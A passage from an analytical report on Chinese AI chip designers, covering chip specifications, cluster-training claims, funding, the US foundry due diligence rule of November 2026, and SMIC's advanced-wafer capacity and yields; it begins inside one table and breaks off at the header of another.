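| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 4 nm | Shipping |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 | 288 | 22 | 3 nm | Announced for second half of 2026 |

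The H20 and H200 figures come from Enflame's answers to the exchange, and the S5000 figures come from Moore Threads' annual report summary. The MetaX figures are approximate and come from press reports. The rest are specifications the makers announced. None of the TPP figures is a measured result.

The dashes are typical of the industry in China. In its answers to the exchange, Enflame listed the speed, memory and bandwidth of six Nvidia and AMD chips, but wrote only that its own two products were at a leading level in China. A designer that depends on foreign suppliers has good reason to withhold such numbers, because US officials use them to decide which chips to restrict. The secrecy also makes it impossible to check claims to be "leading".

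Moore Threads is more open, but its main figure is ambiguous. It says that the S5000 performs 1,000 trillion dense AI operations per second, without giving the bit length. ("Dense" means that the figure leaves out the gain from skipping zeros.) Companies usually quote the fastest format, and the narrowest one that Moore Threads lists for this chip is 8-bit:

1,000 × 8 = 8,000

That is about half the H200's score. If the figure were for 16-bit numbers, the S5000 would score 16,000, slightly more than the H200, and Moore Threads would probably have said so.

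Memory is a more serious weakness. The S5000 reads 1.6 terabytes per second from memory, less than the 2.0 of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. At that speed it can read through a 70-gigabyte model at most 23 times a second, compared with 57 for the H20. So although the S5000 has more than three times the H20's TPP, it would be less than half as fast at answering a single user. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) reports the company's claim that the S5000's computing efficiency matches that of the best foreign chips. The claim may hold for some workloads, but the published specifications do not support it in general.

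Biren's BR100 suggests that Chinese engineers could design a chip of the H100's class before any of these companies listed. Biren announced it in 2022 with 1,024 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 16,400 against the H100's 15,800. The chip was made at 7 nanometres and joined two dies in one package. Some independent evidence came from MLPerf, a benchmark that chip companies share. Biren entered a smaller version, the BR104, in September 2022, and it beat the A100 in image-recognition and language tests. The BR100 itself never sold in volume, because US rules cut Biren off from its foundry.

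Chinese companies explain the present gap in different ways. Enflame told the exchange that Chinese chips do less computing per unit of area and of power because it and the foreign leaders have access to clearly different manufacturing processes and packaging. MetaX says that its own circuit designs can make up for the performance lost to an older process. They can both be partly right, since better design can keep more of a chip's calculating units busy, but an older process fits fewer of them in the same area. The designer can add a second die, as Biren did and as Huawei does in the 910C, but each accelerator then uses more of the foundry's output and more electricity.

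Nvidia's chips also keep improving. Rubin's announced TPP is more than 17 times the S5000's, and its memory is about 14 times as fast. Chinese GPU makers are unlikely to close this gap through design alone, whatever their budget, while they cannot use the best manufacturing nodes. A design that competes with the H20 or H200 is a realistic aim, and it may be enough for customers who cannot buy anything newer from Nvidia.

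### Do the chips work in large clusters?

Customers now want more than strong figures for a single chip. Li (2026) argues in *Beyond H100* that Chinese suppliers must now combine good chips with fast links, software and clusters that can train ever larger models.

MetaX has published the most detailed claims. It reports training a model with 128 billion parameters on a cluster of about a thousand of its GPUs. The model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each word and makes the chips exchange a lot of data. The half-year report gives three results:

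- The cluster kept about 95% of its efficiency as it grew to a thousand GPUs, so each GPU did almost as much work as it would in a small group.
- The GPUs achieved 60% to 80% of their theoretical peak in real training.
- In a large-scale test, the cluster ran for more than 14 days without a fault.

The second result is surprisingly high. Meta got about 40% of peak performance from its H100s when it trained Llama 3, a kind of model that is easier to spread over many chips. MetaX could plausibly do somewhat better because its chips are slower, which makes it easier to supply them with data fast enough to keep them busy. But the report doesn't adequately explain a figure twice Meta's. MetaX does not say how it defined the peak, how much text it used for training or how good the finished model was.

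A result from outside the company is much lower. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained SpikingBrain, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on hundreds of MetaX C550s from the C500 series. Training remained stable for weeks, and the GPUs achieved 23.4% of their peak. SpikingBrain has an unusual structure inspired by the brain, and software tuned for ordinary models may have suited it badly. Even so, a prospective customer should treat 60% to 80% as what MetaX's own engineers can get from a model they have tuned carefully, because a customer's first attempt is likely to fall well short of it.

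MetaX's fault-free fortnight also looks too good. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of a thousand H100s would stop about seven times in a fortnight. Either MetaX's cluster was far more reliable than Meta's, or the company picked its best stretch, or it did not count faults from which the software recovered automatically. The last explanation seems most likely, since the report also describes a system that keeps running through network failures.

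There are other signs that the chips can train useful models. MetaX, Tsinghua University and other research institutions released an AI model of magnetic materials trained on a thousand-GPU MetaX cluster. Enflame says it and its customers have used its fourth-generation chips to train several of Alibaba's Qwen models and small and medium versions of Tencent's Hunyuan.

Enflame told the exchange that foreign chips still dominate the initial training of the largest models, those with a trillion parameters, and that few Chinese chips have even been tried for this work. Enflame is seeking investors and has good reason to make its industry look strong, so this admission deserves more weight than its claims of leadership.

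Moore Threads says its clusters can grow to 10,000 GPUs or more, and that the Huagang generation will support more than 100,000. It is also planning a 100,000-GPU cluster with JD Cloud, part of the Chinese online retailer JD.com (杨, 2026, *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%*). If JD Cloud builds the cluster and trains a large model on it, that will be much better evidence than any specification.

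### What happened at Cambricon

Cambricon had gone public five years earlier, in July 2020, and raised about 2.5 billion yuan net. Its *关于公司2025年度募集资金存放、管理与实际使用情况的专项报告* (2026) records two later share sales, which raised 1.65 billion yuan in April 2023 and 3.95 billion in September 2025. The three sales raised about 8.1 billion yuan in total, close to what Moore Threads raised in one.

Cambricon lost money every year from 2020 to 2024, about 3.8 billion yuan in total. Its first profitable quarter since listing was the fourth quarter of 2024. Revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was 4.61 billion yuan, almost 25 times that of a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Cambricon Technologies (688256) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. In all of 2025, Cambricon made a profit of 2.06 billion yuan on revenue of 6.50 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, it made a profit of 3.72 billion yuan on revenue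 of 9.53 billion.

Cambricon says in its report that it cannot calculate the benefit of its research projects separately, because they strengthen its technology and raise profits only indirectly. That is reasonable for research, but it gives investors little basis for judging how much their money produced.

Judging by the dates, the chips behind Cambricon's turnaround must have depended mainly on earlier work, which the IPO and the company's other funds had paid for. By the end of 2024, when its losses stopped, Cambricon had spent only about 487 million yuan of the money it raised in 2023 on the planned purposes and had moved another 250 million to working capital. Its 2025 share sale came after it was already profitable. Cambricon also does not seem to have run out of research money. In 2023 it closed two of its IPO projects, an inference chip for data centres and a chip for smaller devices,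 with 315 million yuan left over.

Cambricon's market changed more abruptly than its spending. ChatGPT set off a race among Chinese internet companies to build large models, while US export controls kept out Nvidia's best chips and, from April 2025, restricted even the H20. The Chinese government is also encouraging the use of domestic AI chips, according to TrendForce, which expects them to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Cambricon gained customers from these changes even though it had been on the US Entity List since December 2022, which cut it off from foreign foundries.

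The share sales still mattered, because they kept Cambricon's engineers working through five years of losses until customers came. Without that money, a company might have closed in 2022 before finishing a good design. The listed GPU makers have reached the market at a better time. Moore Threads said in its prospectus that it expected its first profit in 2027 at the earliest, but it made 38 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. Excluding one-off items, it lost 131 million yuan. It sold the chips behind these results before finishing any of the projects in its IPO plan.

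## Can money buy manufacturing from foundries outside China?

TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea make most of the advanced chips that companies outside China order from foundries. Either would normally accept an order from a designer that can pay, but if the designer is Chinese and the order is for AI chips, the foundry must first check whether US law allows it.

The listed GPU makers would be small customers. In total, they have raised about as much as TSMC earned every two weeks in 2025. A foundry that broke US rules to serve them could lose far more than the GPU makers could pay it.

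### Why a factory in Taiwan follows American rules

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls cover some goods made abroad with American tools or software. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Shanghai can therefore need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

TSMC reportedly suspended work for Biren in October 2022, after the first US controls on AI chips. A year later BIS put Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List with a "footnote 4" marking. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that this marking applies the foreign direct product rule to a particular customer. BIS listed 13 entities in all, including subsidiaries, so the companies could not simply order through a sister company.

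The footnote applies to the customer regardless of the chip, so even a weak design on an old node needs a licence. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, which BIS had not restricted in this way, could still use TSMC if their chips stayed under the US performance limits. Reuters reported in June 2024 that MetaX and Enflame had given TSMC less powerful designs to stay under those limits.

### TSMC's halt in November 2024

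In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei AI accelerator. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US restrictions. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government.

The Commerce Department then ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, and TSMC told those customers that it would stop on 11 November. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the Huawei chips.

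A foundry sees a chip's layout but has to rely largely on the customer to learn who will use the chip. If the customer lies, the foundry may have to pay a fine. That gives TSMC good reason to refuse even some orders that may be legal, and a bigger deposit does little to change that.

### The foundry due diligence rule

Two months later the US government made this caution a general rule. BIS was concerned that designers had misrepresented their chips' capabilities and uses, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says the rule was also meant to help foundries, which had asked for clearer procedures.

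Since January 2025 a foundry has had to presume that a logic chip (one that calculates, as opposed to a memory chip) is a restricted AI chip if it uses the 16/14-nanometre node or below. The same applies to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm, notes that such a chip needs a licence for export to any country. The foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways:

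- The designer is on a US list of approved companies or has provisional authorisation.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by the US government packages the chip and confirms the same count.

A transistor count is a crude measure of computing power, but a foundry can check it without trusting the customer's description of the chip. The rule applies the count to the whole package because a designer could otherwise split a powerful processor into several small dies and join them later.

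Chinese designers used the counts because they could not get onto the approved list. No Chinese packaging company had approval either, so the designers sent packaging orders to Taiwanese companies such as ASE and Powertech, according to TrendForce.

A modest AI chip could stay under the limit of 30 billion transistors. Iluvatar CoreX's Tiangai 100, which roughly matches the H20 in TPP, has 24 billion. Biren's BR100 has 77 billion and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so both would have exceeded the limit. The United States also restricts any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its transistor count. A Chinese designer might therefore have been able to make a rival to the H20 at TSMC, but not a rival to the H200.

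### What changed on 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mostly about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. It also changes the foundry due diligence rule to "reduce the number of pathways to overcome the presumptions" for designers in countries that need a licence to buy advanced AI chips. BIS says it wants oversight of companies from these countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

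A transistor count from the foundry or packager no longer helps a designer that is located in China or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The exclusion also covers other countries of concern, such as Russia, and five countries that BIS considers likely transit points: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the stated target is Chinese-funded front companies in South-East Asia that split AI chips into parts below the limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Because the test includes the parent's headquarters, a Chinese designer cannot avoid the exclusion by ordering through a subsidiary in Europe.

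The approved-designer list is the only one left of the three ways to overcome the presumption. It includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek but no mainland Chinese company, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended the deadline for applications to 31 December. BIS seems unlikely to approve a Chinese GPU maker while it is tightening its control over such companies.

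A Chinese designer has a few other options:

BIS can license a particular order, but it seems unlikely to approve an application for a chip meant to replace Nvidia's, because that would defeat much of the purpose of the controls.

A designer can ask BIS to rule in advance on whether a chip is restricted. If BIS finds that it is not, a foundry can make it as before, according to the Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). This should help designers of phone and car chips more than designers of AI accelerators, because AI accelerators are much more likely to be restricted.

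**Use an older node.** TSMC will generally still make 28- and 40-nanometre chips for the affected customers, provided that the chips use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Google's first TPU, an AI accelerator that it began using in 2015, gives an idea of what such a chip can do. It was a 28-nanometre chip without HBM and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

92 × 8 = 736

That TPP is less than a third of the H20's, and the H20's memory is more than 100 times as fast as that of Google's chip. Engineers could improve on Google's design today, but probably not enough to make a competitive chip for large language models.

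The rule took effect as soon as BIS published it, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027 and BIS may still amend it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions a 30-day grace period for some goods already in transit. The grace period may let a few shipments through, but it gives designers no time to move production.

### What TSMC and Samsung did

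Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC had instructed staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. They said TSMC would also look more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through overseas subsidiaries. TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations and does not comment on market rumours.

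The *Financial Times* had reported a day earlier that TSMC and Samsung had suspended some shipments to Chinese customers pending US licences. It named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, Baidu's chip business Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*. Samsung has not stopped all chip shipments to these two companies, and the number of chips affected is unknown.

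From the evening of 18 November, a separate rumour spread in the Chinese market that Samsung had begun a strict investigation of the companies behind its Chinese foundry orders. 上海证券报, a financial newspaper, asked foundries and chip designers and reported that the claim was inaccurate and that Samsung had issued no such instructions. The newspaper traced the rumour to the BIS rule, which requires foundries to check their customers anyway. Its denial does not contradict the report of suspended shipments, since Samsung could suspend orders to comply with the rule without starting its own investigation.

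### Who still depended on foreign foundries?

Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) reports that several unnamed Chinese AI chip makers were still using Samsung and TSMC before the change. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, but Reuters could not verify how they had arranged it. The transistor-count routes most likely explain this access, because they let a foundry make some advanced chips for Chinese designers without individual licences.

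The evidence for individual companies is patchy.

| Company | Position before 19 November 2026 | Known use of foreign foundries |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads | Licence needed since October 2023 | None known since then |
| Biren | Licence needed since October 2023 | TSMC for the BR100; reportedly now uses Chinese suppliers |
| MetaX | Could use the transistor counts | TSMC for earlier chips; C600 uses a Chinese process |
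| Iluvatar CoreX | Could use the transistor counts | TSMC for the Tiangai 100; current chips unclear |
| Enflame | Could use the transistor counts | TSMC for earlier chips; current chips unclear |
| Baidu (Kunlun) and ByteDance | Could use the transistor counts | Samsung, according to the *Financial Times* |

Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports how three of the companies tried to reassure investors after the rule took effect. Biren gave the clearest answer, saying it had already replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones. A Chinese newspaper reported that Biren buys both manufacturing and packaging in China.

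Iluvatar CoreX said that its operations were normal and that it had close partnerships with several domestic suppliers, which could be true even if TSMC or Samsung still made its most important chips. Enflame said that it was working with Chinese partners to develop AI chips on a domestic supply chain. That describes future chips, so some current ones may still come from abroad.

A company that has to move to another foundry can probably afford the redesign, which should cost less than a new generation of chips. But the new layout, masks and trial chips can easily take a year. During that time, the company can sell only what it has in stock or what another foundry already makes for it.

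### The fall in the shares

On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Enflame's shares fell 20%, MetaX's 14.7% and Moore Threads' 8.3%. A second and broader fall came on 25 November. Yicai's *流片不确定性升温，国产GPU四小龙股价集体重挫* (2026) attributes it to the rule together with rumours about foreign foundries, and gives the day's figures:

| Company | Change on 25 November | Closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Biren | −24.7% | HK$13.04 |
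| Iluvatar CoreX | −18.5% | HK$42.66 |
| MetaX | −11.2% | 328.98 yuan |
| Moore Threads | more than −6% | 265 yuan |

Foundry access cannot explain all of these falls. An index of Chinese semiconductor shares fell 7.0% on the same day, so Moore Threads did no worse than the industry. Biren fell furthest, even though it had already needed a licence to use TSMC for three years and reportedly no longer used it. Investors may have feared that Biren's rivals would now compete with it for capacity at Chinese foundries, or they may have sold GPU shares indiscriminately.

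At lower share prices, companies have to sell more shares to raise the same amount. Biren sold shares at HK$46.20 each in its July placing. To raise as much now, at HK$13.04, it would have to sell three and a half times as many shares, or about 17% of the enlarged company instead of 6%. Most of that decline happened before 25 November, as Biren's shares had closed at about HK$17.30 the day before. They are now a third below their IPO price. MetaX and Moore Threads are better placed to raise money in Hong Kong, since their shares still trade at about three times and more than twice their IPO prices, respectively.

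### Arguments for and against the rule

One argument for the rule is that foundries have difficulty checking who a chip is for. In the Sophgo case, TSMC had the customer's design and still did not know that its dies would end up in Huawei's accelerators. A transistor count would not reveal a chip's final owner, which a front company can hide from a foundry for a long time. Requiring a licence lets the US government examine the customer before the foundry makes anything. Another argument is that Chinese foundries have limited advanced capacity, so each wafer that TSMC does not make is hard to replace.

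This is a reasonable case, but the Sophgo affair came before the January 2025 rule, so it is not evidence that the transistor counts had failed. BIS gives no example of misuse of the counts in its summary of the new rule, and its press release (2026) announcing the rule does not mention foundries. John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on the CCP, calls the rule an important step in keeping chips from America's enemies in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but the committee, like BIS, describes it as a measure against remote access.

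Critics object that the rule covers far more than AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are a decade old and that designers use them for phones, televisions and cars. Before the change, a Chinese phone-chip designer could proceed by showing that its chip had few enough transistors, but now it needs a classification or a licence. An industry source told the *Financial Times* that the US government would probably license consumer phone chips but that the delays could still seriously disrupt production. BIS could address much of this objection by keeping the transistor-count test for chips that are plainly unsuited to AI, such as those with far fewer than 30 billion transistors.

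China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November that the United States was stretching the idea of national security and interfering in normal trade, and threatened countermeasures.

Another objection is that the rule will help China in the long run by speeding up the development of its chip manufacturing. Designers who preferred TSMC now have to give their orders, and some of their engineers' time, to Chinese foundries. An analyst quoted by Yicai expects this to benefit the foundries and the Chinese companies that supply their equipment and materials. Making more large AI chips would give the foundries experience that should help them raise their yields.

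This is partly right, but earlier controls had already pushed the industry in the same direction. Biren had moved to Chinese suppliers and MetaX had put the C600 into production on a Chinese process before November 2026. The new rule adds pressure mainly on companies that had not yet moved. More orders will speed up manufacturing only if Chinese foundries can get enough of the restricted machines to fill them.

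Biren's experience suggests that moving to a Chinese foundry can take years. It lost its foundry in 2022, and its sales took off only in the second half of 2025, though some of that delay surely came from software and finding customers. Companies that move now may be quicker because Chinese foundries have more experience with AI chips, but they will also be competing with one another for capacity. CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, expects the restrictions to hold back the supply of domestic AI chips in the short term, but thinks supply could grow later if China makes progress in HBM, advanced processes and packaging. That seems more likely than an immediate benefit to China, and it means the listed GPU makers have to spend their money at home when capacity there is scarcest.

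## Can money buy capacity at Chinese foundries?

SMIC, the Shanghai foundry that makes most of China's advanced chips, can take orders that TSMC and Samsung have to refuse. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, so it risks little by working for Biren or Moore Threads. But it has little spare capacity. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices. Utilisation reached 97.3% in the third quarter, according to *SMIC rrit fitimin e tremujorit të tretë me 123.4%* (24 ore, 2026). Both figures cover everything SMIC makes, most of it on older nodes, but the advanced lines are probably at least as full.

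### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips

The most advanced scanners, the machines that print a chip's pattern onto the wafer, use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

A shorter wavelength prints finer lines:

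narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. The factor k covers the rest of the process, and engineers can get it down to about 0.28. The best DUV scanners have an aperture of 1.35:

0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

Each line needs a gap of the same width beside it, so the pattern repeats every 80 nanometres. The finest wires on a 7-nanometre-class chip repeat about every 40 nanometres. The "7" no longer refers to any measurement on the chip. An EUV scanner can print such wires in one exposure, but a foundry with DUV scanners has to print the pattern in several passes.

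In the usual method, the foundry prints lines 80 nanometres apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the two sides of each line. It then removes the lines, leaving two thin walls for each one. These walls are 40 nanometres apart and serve as the template for the wires. Doing this twice gives four walls per line. Some layers instead need two or three separate exposures, which must line up to within a few nanometres.

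TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV scanners in 2018 and got good yields, so the method works. But it is expensive, because every pass adds coating, etching, cleaning and inspection. A layer that needs three passes also takes three times as much scanner time as a layer that needs one. SMIC cannot easily buy more scanners, so repeated patterning limits how many wafers it can make. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for chips of this class.

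Each pass is also another chance for a stray particle or a small misalignment to ruin a die. If 30 extra steps each spoil 1% of the dies:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

The foundry then loses about a quarter of its output to the extra steps alone.

SMIC calls its main 7-nanometre-class process N+2. TrendForce describes it as the most advanced process in China that also has the best stability and yield. SMIC is also developing a process closer to 5 nanometres, but this takes even more passes with DUV scanners.

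### From wafers to working dies

A standard formula gives the number of dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d* when each die has area *A*:

dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. For a die of 800 square millimetres, close to the size of Nvidia's H100:

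88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies

At a yield of 50%, each wafer gives 32 good dies, and 10,000 wafers a month give 320,000.

The press has reported lower yields. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* cites a *Bloomberg* report of 20% for Cambricon's 590 and 690 chips. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its Ascend AI chips was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. These figures are not published test results, and companies can define a "good" die differently. Nvidia, for example, switches off some of the computing units on every H100 it sells so it can use dies with a few faults.

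Yield also depends on the size of the die. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, notes that yield falls exponentially as the die grows. In the simplest model:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

We can use this model to turn the reported yields into defect rates. Cambricon has not published its die sizes, but if its 20% yield is for a die of 800 square millimetres, SMIC's process leaves about 0.20 fatal defects per square centimetre. Huawei's 40% yield, on a die that Epoch AI estimates at about 665 square millimetres, implies a rate of 0.14. For a 50% yield on the 800-square-millimetre die, the rate would have to be 0.087. The table shows how many good dies 10,000 wafers would give at each rate.

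| Die area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.20 defects per cm² | At 0.14 | At 0.087 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 64 | 130,000 | 210,000 | 320,000 |
| 665 | 80 | 210,000 | 320,000 | 450,000 |
| 400 | 143 | 640,000 | 820,000 | 1,010,000 |

Halving the die area helps most when the defect rate is high. At the worst defect rate, 10,000 wafers give 640,000 of the smallest dies. A designer can join these in pairs to make 320,000 processors, each with the same silicon area as the largest die. That is two and a half times the 130,000 it would get by making each processor in one piece. At the best defect rate, pairing gives only about 60% more processors.

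Huawei has cut its dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably because of yield at SMIC. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise suggests that Chinese designers could reach reasonable yields and large volumes with smaller dies and advanced packaging. But this approach requires more packaging, and data moves more slowly between two dies than within one.

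Chip designers can cover the cost of low yield more easily than they can replace the lost dies. If TSMC charges $10,000 for a 7-nanometre wafer and SMIC charges $15,000, a good 800-square-millimetre die costs about $1,200 from SMIC at a 20% yield, compared with $200 from TSMC at 80%. A designer can absorb the extra $1,000 on an accelerator that sells for $10,000 or more, though it would ruin a business that sells cards for $2,000. But four out of five SMIC dies are still discarded, and the designer can replace them only with more wafers.

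### How many advanced wafers does China make?

SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two.

The highest estimate comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a supply model published in September 2025 by the American chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, which calls its capacity figure conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives a much lower estimate from people who spoke to the Japanese business newspaper *Nikkei*. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports an estimate from the Swiss bank UBS, which covers a wider range of nodes and is based at least partly on industry conversations. The figure for Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, comes from heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

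| Estimate | What it covers | Present capacity (wafers a month) | Expected or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025 | 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| *Nikkei*'s sources | All of China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm class | fewer than 20,000 in early 2026 | 100,000 within one to two years |
| UBS | China, 28/22 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 | further growth |
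| heise online | Hua Hong, 7 nm class | just starting | several thousand by end of 2026 |

Some of *Nikkei*'s sources also mentioned a government target of another 500,000 wafers a month by 2030.

The estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimates what SMIC's lines could make, while *Nikkei*'s sources seem to describe what China actually produces, and a new line can take many months to fill. The UBS figure supports the lower estimate, since it includes older nodes and is still at most 50,000. The true number for early 2026 is therefore probably closer to 20,000 than to 45,000, although none of these sources had access to SMIC's own records.

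Uncertainty about yield makes the range of possible output even wider. With 20,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield on 800-square-millimetre dies, China could make about 256,000 good dies a month. With 60,000 wafers and a 50% yield, it could make 1.92 million, or seven and a half times as many. Both figures are upper limits, because phone processors use the same production lines.

By the same arithmetic, SemiAnalysis is wrong to say that Huawei gets "millions" of Ascend dies a month from at most 20,000 wafers. Even if every die worked, 20,000 wafers would give only 1.6 million dies of 665 square millimetres. A figure of millions a year would be plausible.

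SMIC added capacity for about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to AnySilicon. At that pace, its monthly capacity would grow by 32,000 wafers in a year, counting all its nodes. The 15,000 additional advanced wafers that SemiAnalysis forecasts for 2026 would take up almost half of this growth, which is possible. China's target of 100,000 requires at least 80,000 more, equal to two and a half years of SMIC's entire expansion, so other companies would have to contribute a lot.

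Hua Hong is the most useful of these for the listed GPU makers, because it makes chips for outside customers. It used to concentrate on older nodes. *Nikkei* reports that central and local governments pressed large chipmakers to expand, and that Huawei gave Hua Hong technical help. If "several thousand" means 5,000 wafers a month, Hua Hong could make about 64,000 working large dies a month at a 20% yield. A new line's yield would probably be lower at first.

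Huawei is also building its own capacity. In 2025 the *Financial Times*, as cited by TrendForce, reported that one plant for Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of the year and two more in 2026. At full output, the three could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports a similar forecast from SemiAnalysis. *Nikkei*'s February 2026 account is more modest, describing one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, as aiming for nodes below 10 nanometres. Pilot lines produce too little to supply a mass market, so the 2025 forecasts now look optimistic.

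### Who else wants the wafers?

Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's capacity is a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than the ability to design them. The queue for that capacity has probably grown since they wrote in July, because the US rule of November 2026 pushed more Chinese designers towards domestic foundries.

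Huawei is the GPU makers' largest competitor for foundry capacity. In SemiAnalysis' baseline, Huawei's Ascend chips need up to 20,000 SMIC wafers a month. If *Nikkei*'s sources are right about total output, that would be more than China made in early 2026, and nothing would be left for anyone else. If SemiAnalysis is right, about 40,000 would remain in 2026 for phone chips and all the other designers. The GPU makers' chances of getting wafers depend heavily on which estimate is correct, and they presumably know more about this than outsiders do.

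Huawei has also relied partly on a stockpile of Ascend dies made by TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had collected more than 2.9 million of them, and in September 2025 expected them to run out within nine months. SMIC would need about 138,000 wafers to replace that stock at 21 good dies per wafer, the lowest figure above for a die of Huawei's old size. As the TSMC dies run out, Huawei needs more dies from SMIC to keep its output steady.

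Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If each chip contains one 800-square-millimetre die, that takes about 3,300 wafers a month at a 20% yield, or 1,600 at 40%. Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC could give Cambricon more wafers only by giving fewer to other strategically important customers, including Huawei, whose phone chips are made on the same family of nodes.

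### How does SMIC choose?

SMIC does not explain how it divides its advanced wafers, so we have to infer the method from its behaviour and its customers' accounts.

SMIC has been raising its prices, so price plays some part in who gets capacity. But the queue of 15 companies suggests that SMIC charges less than the market would bear and also uses other criteria. If it sold only to the highest bidders, the price would rise until some designers gave up and the queue disappeared.

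A foundry improves its yield on a design by making many copies and tracing the faults, so one large order is easier to run than ten small ones. This favours Huawei and Cambricon over the listed GPU makers.

Government priorities are likely to matter too. State-backed investors are SMIC's largest shareholders, and Huawei is central to the government's plans for domestic chips. This doesn't prove that officials assign wafers to particular companies. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, gave a commercial explanation, saying that SMIC had shifted capacity towards Chinese customers because their demand was growing faster than other customers' (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC has little capacity left to shift, as Chinese customers already provided 90.8% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

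The new money should help most directly with the last criterion, payment in advance. A deposit shows that the customer is serious and protects the foundry if the customer cancels.

### What the companies have paid in advance

The designers' accounts show how much money they have committed to supplies. The Moore Threads and Cambricon figures below are for the end of September 2026, from 郑's report for Yicai. The MetaX figures are for the end of June, from its half-year report.

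| Company | Prepayments (billion yuan) | Change since end of 2025 | Inventory (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
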